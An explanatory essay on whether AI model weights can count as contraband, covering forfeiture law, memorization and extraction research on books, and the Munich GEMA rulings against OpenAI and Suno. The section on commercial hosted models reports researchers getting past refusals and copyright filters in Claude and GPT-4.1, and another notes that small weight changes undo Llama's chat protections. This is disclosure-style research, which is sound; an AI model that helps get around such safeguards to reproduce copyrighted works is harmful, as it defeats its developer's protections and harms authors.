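# Can AI model weights be contraband? Memorized material, deletion orders and the recall of models

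## What contraband is and how a file of weights could qualify

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. They are stored in an ordinary computer file, which a company can copy, sell, publish or carry across a border on a drive. Some of these files can reproduce a novel or a photograph from their training data almost exactly. Others were made to generate images of child sexual abuse. Courts, legislatures and regulators have to decide when the law should treat such a file like the book or the image, as something people may not copy, import or, in some cases, keep.

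Copyright has produced most of the litigation. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, but find that courts paid little attention to the status of the model itself until November 2025. Then a German court held that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, and an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. Criminal law, consumer protection, data protection and export control also apply to model weights, on different grounds.

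### Two kinds of contraband

In everyday speech, contraband means smuggled goods. Lawyers use the word more broadly, and American lawyers draw a distinction within it that appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *One 1958 Plymouth Sedan v. Pennsylvania* (1965). The case began in December 1960, when two Pennsylvania liquor officers noticed a car riding low at the back and followed it over the bridge from New Jersey into Philadelphia. They searched it without a warrant and found 31 cases of liquor that had no Pennsylvania tax seals. The state went to court to take both the car and the liquor.

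The state relied in part on two earlier cases in which the Court had remarked that the government need not return illegally imported narcotics or an unregistered still, even after an unlawful search. The Court replied that those things were contraband per se, meaning that possessing them is itself a crime, so returning them would put the owner back in breach of the law. It saw "nothing even remotely criminal in possessing an automobile". The car was derivative contraband, a lawful thing that the state may seize only because of its link with an offence, in this case the owner's alleged use of it.

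The label affects both what the government must prove and whether forfeiture is mandatory. The government can keep narcotics however it obtained them, but to take the car Pennsylvania had to prove the illegal use, and the Court held that it could not do so with evidence from an unconstitutional search. Pennsylvania law also made forfeiture mandatory for illegal liquor and stills but discretionary for vehicles. Discretion makes it possible to consider whether forfeiture is proportionate to the offense, and the car was worth about $1,000, twice the largest fine a first offender faced. Because a still is contraband per se, equipment can qualify even when it contains none of the forbidden product.

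### Weights, training and generation

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a model as a small run file, which sets out its architecture, and a much larger file of weights. To train the model, a developer runs a huge collection of examples through it. A program compares the model's output with each example and adjusts the weights that contributed to the error. After enough rounds, the weights encode regularities in the data, for instance that "time" usually follows "once upon a".

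A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate decoding rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, write the model as a function f_θ, where θ stands for the weights, and the decoding rule as a second function, g. The file of weights supplies only θ. With the same file and prompt, the text will in principle be the same every time if g always picks the most probable token, but it will vary if g samples at random.

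The way a developer releases a model determines who controls the rest of the machinery. Anyone can download, copy and run an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series, with any decoding rule. The weights of a hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, stay on the provider's servers, and users reach the model through an app or interface. The provider can filter prompts and outputs, so a hosted model may have a page of a novel in its weights without ever showing that page to users.

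The phrase "in its weights" needs care, because no address in the file holds a readable page or picture. A computer stores each document in its own portion of a disk and keeps an index of where it is, but a model has no such index. The traces of one image are spread across many weights, each of which can also contribute to many other images or words. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a model trained on Disney comics, which may have no "Scrooge McDuck" parameter.

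That alone does not distinguish weights from other digital files, since a JPEG picture is also a list of numbers that nobody can read by eye. The difference lies in getting the picture back. Standard software decodes a JPEG with no further information from the user, whereas a model needs a prompt, and there may be no straightforward way to discover which prompt works. An officer who seizes a file of weights cannot open it and list the contents. She can run it and look at the results, but with a suspected generator of sexual images this risks creating new ones, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, warn. (The initials stand for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.)

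### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Most training data cannot survive intact in the weights. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that his company had compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes, or about one to two bytes per image. A few items nevertheless survive almost intact.

Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Extraction occurs when a user deliberately prompts the model and gets it to output such a copy. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user sought it. Memorization is a property the file acquires in training, while extraction and regurgitation happen when somebody runs the model.

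In one of Cooper and Grimmelmann's examples, researchers gave Stable Diffusion the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a photograph of her from the training set, slightly grainier and shifted. Another user asked an image model for Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. The results showed a recognizable Vader, which may raise separate copyright problems, but they matched no training image because no photograph of that accident exists. The model had combined features of many pictures, which Cooper and Grimmelmann do not count as memorization.

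Some critics argue that the user's prompt does the copying. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could find a *New York Times* article on a toothpick by measuring the toothpick precisely enough and translating the result, and so might as well sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that all the information in his example comes from the measuring instructions. When a chatbot continues an article with paragraphs that weren't in the prompt, the information must come from the weights. Their answer is convincing for long passages but much less so for a ten-word phrase, which a model could produce by chance.

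Extracting an item from a model proves that the model memorized it, but a failed attempt may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. No known method can guarantee that a model has not memorized something in its training data.

### Four grounds for treating weights like prohibited material

A lawyer can argue that weights should be treated like prohibited material because of their contents, purpose, origin or capability. People often confuse these four grounds, although a model can meet any one of them without meeting the others.

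The contents ground applies when the weights contain the material, which in practice means that the model has memorized it. How much memorization the law requires is in dispute. Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is an object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, directly or with a machine, and Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. They think that if a passage emerges once in a thousand varied attempts, the file probably holds the ingredients of the passage rather than a copy of it.

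A similar argument can be made in criminal law. Official guidance in both Britain and the United States treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image itself, so zipping a file is no defense to a possession charge. Mai and colleagues doubt that this reasoning applies easily to weights. A zip file corresponds one-to-one with the picture inside it, whereas weights encode a function learned from the whole training set. The technical question is whether anyone can recover a specific image from them.

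Suppose the imagined comics model redraws the first panel of a 1952 Scrooge McDuck story on request, its developer bought every comic and wanted a general drawing tool, and the model is far too weak to worry a government. The model could then be unlawful only because of what it contains.

The purpose ground covers weights that somebody made or adapted to generate prohibited material. It is the basis of the British offence of possessing a child sexual abuse image-generator, and it does not depend on memorization. Suppose a man trains a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes a limited set of a model's weights, on a few clothed photographs that a colleague has published of herself, so that a general image generator will produce nude pictures of her. No nude picture of her exists, so the file cannot contain one. He obtained the photographs openly, and the add-on has no capability that would concern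 an export authority, so the use he made it for is the only ground for treating it as contraband.

Proving a model's purpose from its file alone is hard. Mai and colleagues describe investigators who seize an image generator without any prompts or outputs, and observe that a general-purpose model can also produce explicit pictures, so a file's capabilities do not show what its maker intended.

Origin is about how the developer got the training data. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has ordered companies to delete models built from data they obtained unlawfully. Suppose a firm copies its customers' pet photographs without permission and uses them to train a classifier, a model that answers only "cat" or "dog". Even if nobody can recover a photograph from the classifier, and it generates no images, serves a harmless purpose and threatens no one, the firm still built it from photographs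 it took without permission. Training a real model on a work does not always mean that the model holds the work either. Lemley and Cooper extracted a near-exact copy of the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, but could not extract Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. Of the four grounds, origin is the closest to derivative contraband, although the classifier is the product of an offence, whereas the Plymouth was allegedly used to commit one.

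Under the capability ground, a state controls weights for what they can do, regardless of what they contain or what their maker intended. Minnesota's law on "nudification" comes close to this approach. It forbids the owner of a website or software service to let users undress a picture of an identifiable person, and it applies because of what the service does, whereas Texas law considers the developer's intent. Export control is the larger example. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its Diffusion Rule, which would have extended controls from chips to model weights, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. Such a rule could cover a powerful hosted model even if its developer had licensed all the training text and sold the model for office work.

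The rule excluded weights that a developer had published, however capable the model was. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most powerful open-weight models of its time, which people anywhere could download.

### What depends on the answer

Liability for mere possession is the most serious consequence and the least common. The British *Crime and Policing Act 2026* prohibits possessing a generator of child sexual abuse images, and its definition of the prohibited "thing" includes information in electronic form. For nudification tools, the government's summary of the Act lists making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply, but not possessing. In the terms of the Plymouth case, Parliament has made the image generators contraband per se, but not the nudification tools. Under copyright law, a developer whose model contains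 a copy of a novel has on the face of it infringed by making the model, even if nobody ever prompts it for the text, though a defence such as fair use may excuse the copying.

Anyone who downloads such a model also copies the novel, including a company that saves the weights to its own server. Developers of open-weight models are therefore exposed to larger claims than providers of hosted models, who keep their copies in-house. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for the difference, but think it follows from a strict reading of the law.

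At a border, officials may be able to seize goods that are lawful to own. The U.S. Supreme Court based its Plymouth ruling on an older case, *Boyd*, in which the government tried to forfeit 35 cases of imported plate glass over unpaid duty, although the glass itself was legal. A drive containing model weights could be seized in the same way if the law counts the file as an infringing import or a controlled export. However, most weights cross borders over a network, where customs officers don't handle them.

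Finally, a court may order destruction under section 503 of the US Copyright Act. The section covers infringing copies and the "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and similar articles used to make them, so a plaintiff could argue that a model is either one. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models. Such an order would also destroy the model's other abilities, because nobody can identify and delete only the weights that hold one article.

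## How much of a book a language model holds: the extraction experiments

Researchers were recovering training data from language models before authors began suing over it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published the original paper on the subject in 2021, and two years later they recovered training images from image generators, including the Ann Graham Lotz photograph. Also in 2023, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others got ChatGPT to output training text. They did not know what OpenAI had trained it on, so they counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens exactly matched text in a collection that OpenAI had probably used. Their longest exact match was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

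These experiments established that models memorize some of their training data. An author who sues usually needs to know how much of one book is in one model, and finding that out required a better measure.

### The probability of a passage

The standard test splits 100 consecutive tokens from a book into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix (about 38 words). The tester gives the model the prefix and checks whether it produces the suffix exactly. Most early studies used a decoding rule that always picks the most probable next token, so the result for each passage was a single yes or no.

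That version misses passages that a model produces often but not every time. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model with 13 billion weights, samples its continuation of one prefix, it produces Fitzgerald's exact next 50 tokens about one time in seven. When it picks the most probable token at each step, it always produces slightly different wording, so the older test doesn't count the passage as extracted.

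The newer approach calculates the probability p of the exact suffix. Let q₁ be the probability that the model assigns to the first token of the suffix given the prefix, q₂ the probability of the second token given the prefix and the first token, and so on. Then

p = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

To find p, the tester runs the whole passage through the model once and reads off the probability of each token that comes next in the book. An expert who has both the weights and the book can therefore check every page without generating any text. Users of hosted models usually can't see these probabilities, so outsiders have to test those models by prompting them.

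The decoding rule also affects p. Most of the book experiments use top-k sampling with k = 40, which picks each token at random from the 40 most probable, weighted by their probabilities.

If the tries are independent, the chance of getting the suffix at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p = 0.01, a 95% chance of success requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, the tester needs 299 tries. The table gives the same calculation for other values, along with the average probability per token that each implies (the geometric mean, p^(1/50)).

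| Probability of the 50-token suffix | Average probability per token | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.986 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.955 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.912 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.871 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻²¹ | 0.380 | about 3 × 10²¹ |

The per-token averages make coincidence an implausible explanation for the first four rows. To produce a suffix half the time, a model must assign the book's own wording an average probability of about 0.986 at each of 50 tokens, and a novelist's wording is not nearly that predictable from knowledge of English alone. Even a model that assigned the author's next token a probability of 0.5 every time, which would be remarkably good for unfamiliar prose, would produce the passage only about once in a quadrillion tries.

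Exact matching is also strict, since a copy with one changed comma fails. In the *Gatsby* example, two other continuations differ from the book by a few tokens, and adding their probabilities to that of the exact text raises the total from 0.14 to 0.36. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They flagged 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages they tested using exact matching, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences. For some passages, the exact text had a probability of zero, but a near copy's probability exceeded 0.85.

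### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied the probability measure to 200 books and 14 open-weight models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which they have since revised. All the books came from Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books that circulated by file-sharing and that Meta used to train its Llama models. The team picked 100 at random. The other 100 included works by the authors suing Meta, popular titles and some obscure ones.

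For each book, the researchers moved a 100-token window through the text in overlapping steps and calculated p for every suffix. They counted a suffix as extracted if p was at least 0.001. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took 394 days of GPU time.

The table shows coverage for seven of the books. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. Alibaba makes Qwen. Microsoft makes Phi 4 and did not train it on whole copyrighted books.

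| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.6% | 34.8% | 96.3% | 58.2% | 1.7% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 16.2% | 67.3% | 81.2% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 0.8% | 3.3% | 39.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| *Catch-22* | 0.6% | 2.6% | 15.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| *Beloved* | 0.5% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
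| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The models memorized little of most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim*. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized more than any other model in the study, most books have coverage below 2%, and for many the only extractable text is the copyright notice. But that model memorized essentially all of Orwell's novel. The novel's coverage is only 81%, probably because the Books3 copy includes an editor's foreword and an appendix that the model did not memorize.

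A coverage figure is hard to interpret without the minimum extraction probability, p, used to calculate it. For *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, coverage falls from 96.3% at a minimum p of 0.001 to 90.9% at 0.01, 75.4% at 0.1 and 43.3% at 0.5. At 0.5, a user who supplied the right prefixes could expect to get more than two-fifths of the book, in pieces, within a couple of tries per piece.

The amount of text that can be extracted also depends on the length of the prefix. With 50-token prefixes the team could extract about an eighth of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and with 800-token prefixes nearly 80%. For other books the gains were small, and for most they levelled off well short of the whole text. The published percentages are best read as minimums, and they may be far too low for books in the middle of the range.

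Coverage adds up separate fragments, and extracting a novel this way requires already having about half of it to use as prefixes. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues showed that one book could be extracted as continuous text from a very short prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of *Harry Potter*, and used beam search, a decoding rule that follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. They then used the model's own output as the prompt for the next stretch of text, adding only a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested. It is also the clearest evidence so far that a file of weights can hold a complete novel,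 since almost none of the text came from the prompt.

### Memorized or merely predictable

A method that finds *Harry Potter* in a model might also seem to find books that the model was not trained on. To check, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested the Llama models on novels published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the training data. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable of about 62,000 suffixes from Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a p of around 10⁻¹⁶, which is 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

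They also tested Phi 4 on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. They could extract text from only four places in it, including a quotation from the King James Bible and one from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Phi 4 very probably learned these from websites. Finding a passage in a model is therefore weak evidence that the developer copied the particular book in which a claimant found it, unless the passage appears only in that book.

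Short passages are much less reliable evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its training data ended. With ten-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. But the same test would flag about 1.84% of passages that the model could not have memorized, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was just predictable wording. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

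The prompt itself can also supply the text that the model appears to have memorized. One published method searches for an optimized prompt that makes a model output a target sentence, and counts the search as a success if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. It works on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that it worked just as well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Meta had trained the model they used. An expert who reports extraction in court should be able to show that the same procedure fails on comparable text from outside the training data.

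Comparison with unseen text can also detect memorization at much lower probabilities. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired each of four books with a newer book by the same author, removed quotations of older text from the newer one, and took the probability of its most likely remaining passage as the upper limit of what the model could predict without memorization. For Llama 3.1 70B, those limits lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games*, a little under a third of Coates's essays, and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. Each limit rests on a single comparison book, so passages just above it are weak evidence of memorization. If passages must exceed the limit by a factor of 100,000, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* drops to 55.6%.

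Hardly anyone could get most of that text out by sampling. A passage with p = 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. With at most 100,000 tries per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted word for word, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling text extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of tries.

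An expert could truthfully tell a court that the model has memorized two-thirds of the novel, or that a determined user could extract an eighth of it. The smaller figure seems the better guide to whether the file works as a copy, because someone who didn't already have the book could never pick out a passage that turns up once in 10²¹ tries. But more than an eighth may be extractable, since beam search sometimes finds low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 samples, and better search methods may find more.

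### Commercial hosted models

The experiments above required access to the models' weights. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial systems without that access: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. For each book, they supplied a short opening passage and repeatedly asked the system to continue, so everything after the opening had to come from the model.

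Because the researchers did not know what the four companies had trained on, they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that came in the same order as in the book. By that measure, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They also recovered at least 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude. Most of the other attempts yielded 10% of the book or less.

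The length of the longest continuous passage, in words, gives a better sense of what came out:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 | 9,070 | 6,337 | 821 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 571 | 1,816 | 205 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 448 | 275 | 474 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 138 | 836 | 0 |

Grok produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that came to about 3,700 words. The procedure failed on all four systems for *The Duchess War*, a self-published romance, and for a novel that came out in July 2025, after the companies had trained the models.

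Gemini and Grok continued the books when simply asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers got around the refusals. Some of the filters meant to catch copyrighted output also failed. GPT-4.1 began refusing again at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, which is why its figure is only 4.0%. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter, so the 4.0% reflects OpenAI's safeguards at least as much as the contents of the weights.

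These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because nearly all come from a single run per book, with settings that the researchers adjusted separately for each system to get as much text as possible. The *Harry Potter* run cost about $120 on Claude and $2.44 on Gemini. At the higher price, it is easier to buy the book than to extract it. The researchers told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, when the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

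### What makes a model memorize a book

Repetition in the training data is the best-supported explanation. A famous book appears on the web many times, in pirated copies, study guides and collections of quotations, and each repetition adjusts the weights towards the same wording. A. Feder Cooper is an author of all four papers discussed so far in this section, but an independent group, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), found the same pattern in *Memorization*. They used models of the Llama 3 70B family to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* with high similarity from its first 500 tokens. Across the books they tested, they could extract more text from more popular books, which they take as a sign of duplication.

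Patterns within books fit this as well. The seven largest models that Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested, from several companies, all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that people quote widely online. The researchers point out that developers can reduce memorization by first removing duplicates from the training set.

Sales are a poorer guide to how much of a book a model holds. *Fifty Shades of Grey* was among the best-selling novels of the 2010s, yet Llama 3.1 70B holds only 2.7% of it by the coverage measure, against 39.4% of *A Game of Thrones*. Perhaps people bought the book without quoting or reposting it much, but this is a guess, because the study did not count copies in the training data.

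Model size matters much more for books that are common in the training data than for rare ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B belong to the same generation, but coverage of *Harry Potter* is 2.6% for the 8B model and 96.3% for the 70B model. For *Sandman Slim*, a rare book, coverage is only slightly higher in the larger model, at 0.43% compared with 0.29%. If only suffixes with p of at least 0.5 count, the 70B model has less of *Sandman Slim* than Pythia 12B, an older research model about a sixth of its size.

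Training choices account for some of the remaining variation between models. Llama 1 65B is almost as large as Llama 3.1 70B and also trained on Books3, but it memorized only about a third as much of *Harry Potter*. Within each size class, newer Llama models generally memorized more of particular books than older ones. Meta changed several things between versions, so the comparison can't isolate the reason. It also doesn't show whether the trend continued, since the open-weight models that researchers have measured most closely are now well behind the strongest commercial systems.

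Training a chatbot not to reproduce text does not stop it from memorizing that text. Ma and colleagues found that changing a tiny fraction of the weights was enough to undo the protections in the chat version of Llama 3.1, which then produced memorized text again. The protections had suppressed the output but left the text in the file, a problem that also arises with unlearning.

### The capacity argument

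AI companies and some of their defenders argue that a model can't contain its training data because it is far too small. Their arithmetic is sound. Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token, that is about 60 terabytes of text, over 400 times the size of the model. No known method compresses ordinary text that far without losing most of it.

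But this limit applies to the total, and a single book takes up very little of it. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has around 80,000 words, or about half a megabyte of plain text. Uncompressed, it would take up roughly one part in 300,000 of the model's file. A trained model would probably need less space than that, because it already predicts much of the grammar and common phrasing and has to encode only what is peculiar to the book.

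Average memorization rates don't show this unevenness. Lemley and Cooper mention earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, each an average for a particular model, data set and extraction method. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found an average of about 0.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and Books3. In a collection of 200,000 books, that is as much text as 1,200 complete books, although defendants have cited low rates like this to describe memorization as a rare bug. The model could hold this much text as scattered sentences from across the collection or as a few hundred nearly whole novels plus fragments of others. The measurements for individual books suggest something closer to the second pattern, with *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost complete and thousands of other titles probably absent apart from their copyright pages.

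The capacity argument therefore works well against a claimant who says that a model is a copy of all its training data, but not against J. K. Rowling's publisher, which could point to a measurement of one book in one model. An author such as Kadrey would find it much harder to show memorization, although Meta used his novel in the same way. Coates could show extensive memorization of *We Were Eight Years in Power* in Llama 3.1 70B, but would need separate tests for his other books and for every other model. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues conclude that class actions, whose members must share the same essential facts, are a poor fit for claims about memorization.

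## Song lyrics and melodies in the weights: the Munich judgments against OpenAI and Suno

GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, asked ChatGPT for songs, without access to OpenAI's weights or token probabilities. The chatbot returned lyrics by GEMA's members, some word for word and others slightly changed (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). GEMA sued over nine of them, and on 11 November 2025 Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in its favour (case 42 O 14139/24). On 31 July 2026 the same chamber ruled against Suno, an American company whose software generates music, over melodies (case 42 O 763/25). In both cases the court held that the weights contained the works.

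### Nine lyrics

The nine songs included Kristina Bach's hit "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and Rolf Zuckowski's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". GEMA used short prompts. One asked ChatGPT for the chorus of "Atemlos" and gave it little more than the title. The court compared the answers with the real lyrics and concluded that the models had memorized them, because the songs were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

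The court then had to decide whether memorizing a lyric counts as reproducing it. Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", including indirect and partial reproduction. The court asked whether the lyrics were physically fixed in the model and whether people could perceive them, even if only with technical help. Users could perceive them through the chat interface, so the dispute was mainly about fixation.

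OpenAI argued that its models store no training data and only reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. In passages translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court replied that the decisive factor was that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied in it". The court said it could leave open how memorization works in detail, and that it did not matter whether one called the process storage, copying or learning.

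OpenAI also pointed out that ChatGPT only strings together likely words, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The court did not think this made a difference either. According to *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the copyright blog TechnoLlama, the court reasoned that it is enough that someone with suitable tools can make the work perceptible again with some probability, and that weights are no different in principle from bits on a hard drive.

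The phrase "some probability" has no lower limit, so read literally it would cover the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B would produce about once in 10²¹ tries. The court did not need to set a minimum because ChatGPT produced the lyrics on a simple request, but the question became harder to avoid in the Suno case.

### The exception for text and data mining

OpenAI's main defence was the exception for text and data mining in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which Germany adopted as section 44b of its Copyright Act. It lets people copy works without paying in order to analyse them automatically, provided they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. Under the directive, the purpose of the analysis is to generate information such as "patterns, trends and correlations".

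The court accepted that the text and data mining exception covers collecting text and converting it into a machine-readable training set. It accepted that the exception also covers analysing that text for grammar, common terms and relationships of meaning, and putting the results into the weights. But OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics in full, which the court held went beyond analysis and threatened the authors' ability to exploit their songs. OpenAI asked for a reading more favourable to innovation, but the court held that the exception's clear wording ruled this out.

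Commentators disagree about how much training the judgment leaves within the exception. Meese reads it as limiting the exception to data preparation, before training begins. Open Future, in *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), reads it as confirming that developers may train under the exception as long as the model does not memorize.

The Suno judgment largely resolves the disagreement. According to Conventus Law, the court explained that analysis itself does not need an author's permission. The exception covers the copies that analysis requires, such as format conversions and back-ups. A developer whose model learned only patterns would therefore need the exception for its training set but nothing for the finished weights, while a memorized song would require a licence.

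But the court added that if current technology cannot prevent memorization, training on protected works falls outside the exception. No known method can guarantee that a large model has memorized nothing, so on a strict reading this remark would exclude most of what the court had just allowed. On a narrower reading, the test would be whether the developer could have prevented memorization of the works in dispute, for example by removing duplicates from the training set. The judgment against Suno did not depend on this point, because the company also failed on other grounds.

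One of them was lawful access. Suno had copied recordings from YouTube by getting around the "Rolling Cipher", a technical barrier to downloading. Anyone could listen to the six songs there, but the court held that permission to listen did not extend to bypassing the barrier to download them. It also rejected the argument that complying with the EU's AI Act could excuse the copying. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. This summary helps rightsholders enforce their rights, but it does not replace a licence.

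### The order against OpenAI

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and their output. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment. OpenAI must also pay damages and tell GEMA how extensively it reproduced the lyrics and how much revenue it earned from them. The court dismissed only GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

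OpenAI argued that the users who typed the prompts were responsible for the output. The court disagreed because the company had chosen the training data, designed the models and operated them. It said responsibility might shift to a user who "provoked" an infringing answer, but not to one who made a simple request.

The court granted GEMA an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, but did not order OpenAI to destroy the models. A filter would still not be enough for OpenAI to comply fully, because even if it blocked every line of the nine songs, the lyrics would remain in the weights, and on the court's reasoning OpenAI would still be reproducing them. The company would have to remove the lyrics from the model, replace the model or stop keeping it where German law applies. Copyright is territorial, so the German reproduction right covers a copy of the weights on a server in Frankfurt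 but not one in Texas.

### Six melodies

The case against Suno concerned the compositions "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's claim covered only the music, not the lyrics or the rights of performers or record producers.

Suno trained its model in the United States on millions of full-length recordings, including the six songs. Its software split each recording into small numeric units and rounded the values to a limited set of levels, which discards fine detail. Both sides accepted that the finished model does not contain the recordings themselves. The court found that Suno kept the model on servers in Germany, disregarding the company's denial because it came too late.

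GEMA's prompts contained a song's lyrics, its title and a style tag, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. GEMA ran each prompt between 4 and 176 times, for 338 prompts in total. The court compared the resulting tracks with the originals note by note, judging as an average listener would. It found all six works recognizable, including both the melody of "Atemlos" and the way the song builds.

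Suno replied that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court observed that GEMA's claim concerned only six songs, and that research links memorization to how often a work appears in the data. Suno itself had described this mechanism for popular songs.

Suno also argued that GEMA had steered the model towards the originals by entering the full lyrics. Lyrics do constrain a tune, since stressed syllables have to fall on stressed beats, but the court pointed out that a composer could set the same words to entirely different music. If the model reproduced a melody that nobody had given it in the prompt, the melody must have come from the weights.

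The court distinguished open-ended prompts, such as GEMA's, from steering prompts, which contain suggestions or evaluations that push the model towards a particular result. Repeating a prompt did not count as steering, because the input, the weights and the probabilities stay the same each time. Because the court had excluded both steering and chance, it considered a single matching output per song enough. It refused Suno's request for an expert because the company had neither engaged with the research in evidence nor offered another explanation.

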